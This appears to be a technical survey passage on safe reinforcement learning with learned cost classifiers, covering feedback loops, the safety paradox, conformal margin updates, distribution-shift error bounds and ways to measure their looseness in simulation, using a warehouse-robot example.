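Most of the policies trained on a learned cost were safer than their counterparts but earned less reward, as expected when a classifier's errors are mainly false alarms. The obstacle tasks needed far more feedback. In one of them, the evaluator labelled all 1,000 steps in each of about 7,900 runs, nearly eight million steps in total. A script that knew the true cost supplied these labels without error, which people could hardly do for so many steps.

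The loop corrects missed hazards more readily than false alarms. When the classifier labels a hazardous state safe, the policy visits it and receives a label that exposes the mistake, but the policy avoids safe states flagged as hazardous, so those mistakes remain. Chirra and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why policies became too cautious when the method kept only the feedback from about the last two rounds. The other is that the classifier forgets what it learned from the discarded labels. The asymmetry helps safety, but the policy must visit a missed hazard before the classifier can be corrected.

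A learned cost can also still work after a large change of policy. Chirra and colleagues trained one on a simple simulated robot that can only turn and move forwards or backwards. They left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the classifier's inputs, then reused the learned cost for a four-legged robot without further labels. On the circle task, the four-legged robot violated the constraint 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.63% for one trained on the true cost. The simple and four-legged robots faced the same hazards in the same surroundings, so the classifier's inputs may have changed much less than the robots' movements did.

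*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) uses even less information. Its evaluator labels each run only by whether the total cost exceeded a budget, and the learner is given neither the cost nor the budget. The method regularly retrains its safety model on a mix of fresh and old runs, and requests labels where the model's estimates are most uncertain. Average cost stayed within the hidden budget of 25 in all twelve tasks. The method used fewer labelled runs than RLSF in six of the eight tasks in the main comparison. Labelling every run did not significantly change reward or cost, so labelling only the selected runs seems to have lost little.

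### The safety paradox

As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer examples of the thing it must avoid. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that this can undo the progress. They study methods that know the true cost of each state but have to learn how soon a violation will follow from it. The quantity they estimate is

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

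where $T$ is the number of steps until the first violation. $F$ is 1 if the state itself is a violation and 0 if no violation ever follows. Let $\hat F$ be the average of $\gamma^T$ over $K$ sampled runs, and let $\bar T$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of $T$. Their first theorem bounds the relative error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat F-F}{F}\right|\;\le\;\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\bar T}}.$$

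A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so $\bar T$ grows. Their second theorem gives conditions under which $\sigma$ does not fall. It applies to states far from a violation, where each policy still moves closer to one at least half the time. It also assumes that the distance to a violation changes by a limited amount per step, and that the time taken to cover the first stretch is only weakly correlated with the time taken for the rest. Under these conditions, the error bound rises as the policy becomes safer.

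Suppose violations occur independently at each step, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=100$. When the violation rate falls from Policy One's 0.11 to Policy Two's 0.011, the theorem's bound on the relative error rises from 1.7% to 213%, while the actual standard error rises from 0.8% to 5.4% of $F$. The relative error does rise as violations become rarer, but the theorem's bound greatly overstates the increase, mainly because its second term doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows.

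The paradox affects learning but not a final test, because the safer the policy is, the more likely it is that 299 random visits contain no missed hazard.

Yang and colleagues add a second policy, trained to violate the constraint while staying close to the main policy. When more than 95% of recent states look safe in the long run, the second policy collects half of the data, and the total amount stays the same. The method weights each state in the second policy's data by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, multiplied over the steps leading to that state. This product only approximates the true density ratio, because other runs could reach the same state. A limit on the KL divergence between the policies keeps the product from shrinking to nearly zero.

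On 14 simulated tasks, the method had the lowest average cost of the nine algorithms compared and almost the highest reward. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all tasks, and bursts of violations continued to the end of training. With it, the share was about ten times as high in most tasks. Yang and colleagues examined the estimates of $F$ in four tasks and found much smaller errors with the second policy. They intend the method for simulators, where a deliberate violation harms nobody.

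With a learned cost, a developer would have to decide which states the second policy should be trained to reach. If it maximises $\hat c$, it will drive into visible spills and never search for wrap. But it would also visit safe states that the classifier wrongly flags, and labelling those states would correct the false alarms that RLSF leaves in place. Finding missed hazards requires either a simulator that provides the true cost or a search for states on which plausible classifiers disagree.

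### Enlarging the threshold before the next policy

The loop would be safer if the labels from one policy came with a guarantee for the next. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a related problem. The policy there is a controller that relies on an imperfect model of how the system moves. It keeps the system in a safe region by leaving a margin $r$ for the model's error, so a run is safe if the error stays below $r$ throughout.

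Changing the margin $r$ changes the controller, which then visits different states where the model errors are different. A margin chosen to cover the largest model error in 90% of recorded runs may therefore not cover 90% of runs with the new controller.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an extreme case. The system is safe as long as its position $x$ is not negative. The model predicts that a command $u$ changes $x$ at the rate $u$, but the real rate is $-(1+x)u$, which has the opposite sign. The first controller always commands −0.3, so $x$ grows and every run is safe. Errors in these runs lead to a margin of about 1.34. To respect that margin, the next controller issues positive commands, which the model predicts will move the system away from danger. They actually move it towards danger, and every run leaves the safe region.

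Their solution is to add the largest possible effect of the policy change to the margin. They assume that if two controllers start from the same state, the largest model errors in their runs differ by at most $\beta$ times the largest difference between their commands in any state. This follows if the real system, the model and the controllers all respond smoothly, without jumps. If the commands also change smoothly with the margin, the next margin $r'$ only has to satisfy

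$$r'\;\ge\;q+\kappa\,|r'-r|,$$

where $r$ is the current margin, $q$ is the threshold from the current runs, and $\kappa$ combines $\beta$ with the controller's sensitivity to the margin. With $r=2$, $q=1$ and $\kappa=0.3$, the smallest valid margin is 1.23. The controller can't go straight to 1, because the change itself might increase the error by up to 0.23.

Unlike the no-regret argument, this guarantee covers the next controller. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the recorded runs, a run under the next controller is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If $\kappa$ is below 1/3, the margins also settle near a value that matches the errors it produces, and they get closer to it with more recorded runs. An earlier paper, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), applies the same inequality to trajectories instead of model errors.

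The smoothness assumption is less suitable for long runs, because the calculated $\beta$ grows exponentially with their length. Small values of $\alpha$ require many recorded runs. To allow for an unlucky sample, the method computes $q$ at the stricter level $\alpha-\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which has to be positive. For $\alpha=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that takes about 15,000 recorded runs per round.

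In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the margin was meant to cover the model error in 90% of runs. It did so in 99.8% of runs with the method, 87.2% when the margin was set to the latest threshold, and 66.8% when it was never updated. All three versions avoided every collision, so the experiment confirms the coverage guarantee but doesn't show that the extra margin prevented any collisions.

A yes-or-no cost doesn't fit the smoothness assumption, since moving a wheel by a centimetre can put it on the wrap. Distance to the nearest hazard would fit better. Suppose the classifier estimated this distance, and people measured the true distance on recorded runs. When the robot passes two metres from unrecognised wrap, the classifier might estimate five metres, an error of three metres. If the next policy passes half a metre closer, the true distance falls by at most half a metre, so the error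 can't jump as long as the estimate also changes smoothly. The developer could then enlarge the safety distance before the robot reaches the wrap, but only if someone had recognised the wrap and measured the distance to it.

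## Why the bounds are loose and how to measure the gap

Policies One and Two have the same error rate under $\mu$ (0.001), maximum ratio (100), chi-squared divergence (9.84) and total variation distance (0.099), but their missed-hazard rates are 0.10 and 0.001. Swapping the names of the wrap and the loading dock turns one policy's visits into the other's, so every divergence from $\mu$ is the same for both. A bound computed from $m$ and a divergence therefore gives both policies the same value. That value must be at least 0.10 to be valid for Policy One, so it is at least 100 times Policy Two's actual rate.

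What these numbers leave out is whether the policy's extra visits fall on the classifier's errors. The Cauchy–Schwarz step behind the centred chi-squared bound replaces a correlation with its largest possible value, 1. Putting the correlation back gives an exact equation:

$$M(\pi)=m+\mathrm{corr}_\mu(w,\mathbf 1_Z)\,\sqrt{\chi^2\,m(1-m)}.$$

The correlation is between a pair's density ratio and whether the pair is a missed hazard, measured over the training distribution. It is 0.999 for Policy One and zero for Policy Two. A developer can compute it only if they know where the missed hazards are, as in a simulator with true labels. There, it shows how close a policy comes to the worst case for its amount of shift.

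### Slack that costs no new information

A developer can tighten the bounds somewhat using existing data. Inverting the KL divergence gives a tighter bound than Pinsker's inequality. When a harmless state sets the maximum ratio, the developer can use the mixed bound instead. The developer can also carry over only missed hazards rather than total error.

Adding up probabilities over time also loosens the bound. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps, the missed-hazard rate per step is 0.01, and the developer wants to know what fraction of runs contain a missed hazard. The union bound adds the 100 probabilities and gives 1, which is useless. But if the robot takes ten steps to cross a piece of wrap, counting only the first step of each crossing gives an average of 0.1 crossings per run, so at most 10% of runs contain one.

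Bounds that hold for every classifier in a class also include a large term for finite data. Breitholtz (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, computed existing bounds on image classification tasks and found all of them vacuous. The finite-data terms caused much of the looseness, especially where they interacted with the measure of shift. A PAC-Bayes analysis, which measures how far training moves a distribution over classifiers from one fixed in advance, tightened the bounds greatly. When the source and target data distributions overlapped, a simple form of importance weighting gave the tightest bound that could be estimated. Once a cost classifier is trained, the developer can avoid most of this looseness by measuring $m$ on held-out labels, because the size of the class then doesn't matter.

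### Restricting the errors to a class

Total variation allows the missed hazards to be any set of pairs. Siry and colleagues call the resulting bound over-pessimistic for this reason and suggest restricting the sets. Ben-David and co-authors had published a bound of this kind in 2010. It considers only sets on which two members of a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers disagree:

$$d_{\mathcal H}=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_{d^\pi}[h\ne h']-\Pr_\mu[h\ne h']\big|.$$

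For every $h$ in the class,

$$\mathrm{err}_{d^\pi}(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_\mu(h)+d_{\mathcal H}+\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is again the combined error of the best joint classifier. To prove it, let $h^*$ be that classifier. Wherever $h$ is wrong under $d^\pi$, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. The rate of disagreement under $d^\pi$ exceeds the rate under $\mu$ by at most $d_{\mathcal H}$, and under $\mu$ the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these errors gives the bound. (Redko and colleagues define the discrepancy as twice this quantity and halve it in the bound.)

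In the warehouse, using the class of all 16 classifications doesn't tighten the bound, because every set of states is then a possible disagreement and $d_{\mathcal H}$ equals the total variation distance. Suppose instead that the class has three classifiers, one that flags nothing, one that flags only spills, and one that flags both spills and wrap. None of them flags the dock, so extra time there doesn't add to the discrepancy. The discrepancy is still 0.099 for Policy One but falls to 0.04 for Policy Two, and the bounds are 0.100 and 0.041. The remaining 0.04 arises because Policy Two spends less time at spills, and the absolute value counts this decrease as if it were an increase.

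These figures use $\lambda=0$, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out is correct if both distributions share a labelling rule and that rule belongs to the class. If wrap looks like open floor, the last of the three classifiers can't exist. Policy One's discrepancy is then 0.04, and a developer who ignored $\lambda$ would report a bound of 0.041, below the true error of 0.10. The correct $\lambda$ is 0.101, which raises the bound to 0.142, but computing it requires labels from the new policy.

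Even the discrepancy takes a lot of data to estimate. With $n$ unlabelled states from each distribution, the version that Redko and colleagues state adds a sampling term of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d_{\mathrm{VC}}\ln(2n)+\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For a VC dimension of 4, 10,000 states from each distribution and 95% confidence, the sampling-error term added to the estimated divergence is 0.36. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 23 million states from each.

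### A critic for one classifier

The discrepancy of Ben-David and co-authors covers every pair of classifiers, although the developer has only one to worry about. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore fix the classifier $h$ and train a second one, the critic $h'$, to agree with it on the training distribution and disagree with it on the new one. The quantity to maximise is

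$$\Delta(h,h')=\Pr_{d^\pi}[h\ne h']-\Pr_\mu[h\ne h'].$$

If $h'$ were the true labelling, $\Delta$ would be exactly the increase in error. The bound $\mathrm{err}_\mu(h)+\Delta(h,h')$ therefore holds whenever the critic's $\Delta$ is at least as large as the true labelling's. For the three-member class, the bound is 0.100 for Policy One and 0.001 for Policy Two, and both values are exact. If wrap looks like open floor, no critic can flag it, and the bound for Policy One falls to 0.001 even though the true rate is 0.10.

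Rosenfeld and Garg used linear critics on the classifier's internal features or raw output scores, and tested the method on 11 image datasets. The table leaves out classifiers trained to make the two distributions look alike.

| Method | Average distance from true error | Cases where true error stayed within the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold of Garg and colleagues | 0.067 | 30% |
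| Critic on output scores, no sampling term | 0.083 | 76% |
| Critic on output scores | 0.150 | 99% |
| Critic on all features | 0.281 | 100% |

The more accurate predictions were too low more often. An average distance of 0.15 can still be informative when errors are tens of percent, but the warehouse budget is 0.02. The sampling term alone exceeds that budget, at 0.027 with 10,000 examples from each distribution and 95% confidence.

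A poorly trained critic makes the bound look tighter than it is. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more classes, the usual training losses can fail to maximise $\Delta$ even with unlimited data. Training with the paper's replacement loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. With only two classes, such as safe and unsafe, the old and new losses are equivalent, so a cost classifier doesn't have this problem. With either loss, though, the bounds failed more often than permitted when the permitted failure probability was small.

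### Learning where the errors are

Error rates for separate regions can tighten the bound without any assumption about the classifier class. Let $C_k$ be the maximum ratio in region $k$, and $m_k$ the share of all training visits that are missed hazards in that region. Then

$$M(\pi)\le\sum_k C_k\,m_k.$$

For Policy Two, the dock has a ratio of 100 but no missed hazards, and no other state has a ratio above 1. The bound is therefore $100\times0+1\times0.001=0.001$. For Policy One, the wrap has both the high ratio and the missed hazards, so the bound stays at 0.10.

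The developer has to confirm that the dock is safe, but a log of 10,000 labels contains only about ten dock states. Even if all ten labels are clean, the miss rate there could be as high as 26%, which would add 0.026 to Policy Two's bound. However, 44 clean labels from random dock visits under the new policy, together with a log containing ten misses elsewhere, are enough to show that $M$ is at most 0.01 at 95% confidence. Sampling from all of Policy Two's visits instead would require 299 labels. The developer must choose the regions before looking at the errors, and the method fails if a region mixes wrap with floor that looks the same.

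Knowing the hazard's shape can replace labels. If someone measures half a metre of clearance at a point, the robot's reference point can move anywhere in a circle of that radius around it without reaching the hazard. The missed-hazard rate is then at most the share of passed visits that fall outside all such circles.

Unlabelled states from the new policy supply the density ratios and the share of time in each region, and they can also trigger a warning. Marchant and colleagues tested a method that trains critics to disagree with a deployed model on new data and raises an alarm if they disagree more than they would on familiar data. On heart-disease records with five severity levels, 20 unlabelled patients were enough to rank a harmful shift above a harmless case 98% of the time. Such an alarm could alert a developer that Policy Two is doing something new at the dock, but it would not show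 whether the dock is safe.

Labels from the new policy can also replace old ones when training the classifier. In the analysis that Redko and colleagues describe, old labels stop helping once there are about $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/A^2$ new ones, where $A$ is the discrepancy plus $\lambda$ and a sampling term. For Policy One and the class of all 16 classifications, that is about 400 labels without the sampling term. The rule is also pessimistic, because it comes from minimising a worst-case bound. If the true constraint is in the class and the old labels are correct, there is no reason to discard them.

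### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is. The new distribution and the true labels aren't chosen to defeat a particular classifier, and if they were, test accuracy would be exactly zero. They also think that if every simple labelling that fits the training data implies a low error for the classifier, a low error is more likely than a very complex true labelling. This argument is reasonable for changes like new lamps in the warehouse or a different brand of packaging.

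The worst case that the bounds assume only partly applies to an optimised policy, because the true cost stays fixed but the training algorithm helps choose the new state distribution. The algorithm has no access to the true cost, however, so it searches only for reward among the states that the classifier passes.

The outcome therefore depends on how reward and missed hazards are related. Suppose the warehouse has ten kinds of rare, unflagged state, each with a share of 0.001 under $\mu$, and only the wrap is unsafe. A policy spends an extra 0.099 of its time in one of them. If reward is unrelated to the hazard, that state is the wrap one time in ten, and the missed-hazard rate averages 0.011, about a ninth of the worst case of 0.10. If the quickest route crosses the wrap, that state is always the wrap, and the rate is always 0.10. Even when reward is unrelated to the hazard, one policy in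 ten has a rate of 0.10, so the average does not bound the rate of the policy that training returns.

Experiments give some support to each side. Pandit and colleagues found fewer missed hazards in the language model trained against their classifier than in a comparison model, while Laidlaw and colleagues found that optimising proxies drove true reward far below the base policy's. Marchant and colleagues altered up to half of the target images to widen the gap between the true error and the critic's bound. They conclude that the bound's assumptions may fail in practice, but their attack is harsher than policy optimisation because it uses the true labels.

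The classifiers that the table above leaves out are a closer parallel. They were trained to make the old and new data hard to tell apart, which indirectly keeps the critic's discrepancy small. For these classifiers, the critic on output scores gave a valid bound in only 75% of cases, compared with 99% for the others. Optimising something related to the quantity in the bound was enough to make the bound fail more often, even though nobody had searched for errors.

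A class-restricted bound or a critic therefore seems a sensible estimate when the shift comes from changes in the world. If the policy is trained against the classifier, the worst-case bound is the safer default until the developer has measured how the missed-hazard rate changes with optimisation.

### Measuring the gap in simulation

A simulator that knows the true cost makes this measurement possible, as long as the training algorithm never uses the true cost.

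1. Collect data with a starting policy, train the cost classifier, and measure $m$ on held-out states.
2. Optimise policies at several strengths, for example by saving the policy at regular intervals or varying the penalty for leaving the training data.
3. Run each policy on fresh episodes. Record its predicted violation rate, its true missed-hazard rate and its density ratios.
4. Compute each bound and divide it by the true missed-hazard rate. Record the correlation between the density ratio and the misses as well.
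5. Repeat with classifiers trained on different samples of labels, since a single classifier has only one set of blind spots.
6. For comparison, train policies on unrelated rewards until they have shifted equally far from $\mu$.

The last step separates the effect of the shift from the effect of seeking reward. If the policies trained on the real task reward have a higher correlation than the comparison policies, that reward is steering them towards the classifier's errors.

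In the warehouse example, strength can be the share $t$ of visits that come from the optimised policy, with the rest from $\mu$. The maximum-ratio bound is then $0.001(1+99t)$, which is 0.011 at $t=0.1$ and 0.051 at $t=0.5$. The true rate equals the bound at every strength if the optimised policy is Policy One, but stays at 0.001 if it is Policy Two. With Policy Two, the bound is therefore 11 times too high at $t=0.1$ and 51 times at $t=0.5$. We would learn little about the gap at full strength from a single measurement at low strength.

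Estimating the rate of rare misses takes many samples, even when labels are free. Estimating a missed-hazard rate of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 10% requires observing about 100 misses, which takes about 100,000 independent visits.

Dividing a bound by the looseness measured in simulation gives a number that is no longer a guarantee on the real robot. Rosenfeld and Garg tried a similar correction. They adjusted earlier error estimates to reach a chosen level of coverage on all datasets but one, then tested them on the one left out. The adjusted estimates came close to the chosen level but didn't reach it. A measured gap can still help a developer choose between bounds or decide where to collect labels.

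### A hazard critic's errors on executed actions

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this procedure for policies learned from fixed logs. Their method, FOCAL, trains a hazard critic to predict the worst constraint violation that will follow an action. At each step, the policy proposes 16 actions. FOCAL discards those that the critic classifies as leading to a violation and executes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. Average cost stayed within the limit on every benchmark task.

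They then compared the critic's verdict on each executed action with what happened later in the episode. In their terminology a "positive" is a feasible action, so a false positive is a missed hazard and a false negative is a false alarm. Their false-positive rate $f$ is a share of unsafe steps, not of all steps. The share $u$ of steps that were unsafe follows from $f$, the false-negative rate $g$ and the precision $p$, which is the share of "feasible" verdicts that were correct:

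$$\frac{u}{1-u}=\frac{(1-p)(1-g)}{p\,f},\qquad M=f\,u.$$

| Task | Unsafe steps | Share of unsafe steps missed | Missed-hazard rate $M$ | False-alarm rate $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 13.5% | 25.7% | 3.5% | 28.0% |
| CarCircle | 16.2% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| AntCircle | 26.3% | 22.1% | 5.8% | 23.0% |

Two velocity tasks had no violations in 20,000 steps each, so their false-positive rate is undefined. The main results list an average cost of zero for CarCircle, but these figures imply violations, so the two evaluations don't seem to cover the same episodes.

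These rates aren't directly comparable with the warehouse's budget of 0.02, because a step counts as unsafe if a violation occurs at that step or any later one. If an episode ends in a single violation, every earlier step counts as unsafe. The critic also estimates whether some policy could still avoid a violation, while the reference label records what FOCAL did. If the critic correctly judges that a safe continuation exists and FOCAL later violates the constraint, the step counts as a miss.

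The number of proposed actions is a convenient measure of optimisation strength, since more proposals give the policy more chances to find an action that the critic wrongly accepts. Keswani and colleagues varied this number from 1 to 64 on five tasks, and average cost mostly fell or stayed at zero. On a one-legged robot, going from 1 to 16 proposals raised the normalised return from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered cost from 40% of the limit to zero. Extra proposals also raise the chance that at least one is safe, which may outweigh the added opportunities for error.

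That experiment measured return and cost but not the critic's errors. Recording the missed-hazard rate at each number of proposals, and on the logged actions as a baseline, would show whether choosing among more proposals finds more of the critic's mistakes. To separate those mistakes from FOCAL's later errors, a developer could restart the simulator from each approved action and let the most cautious available controller finish the episode. If that controller avoids a violation, the critic was right to approve the action.
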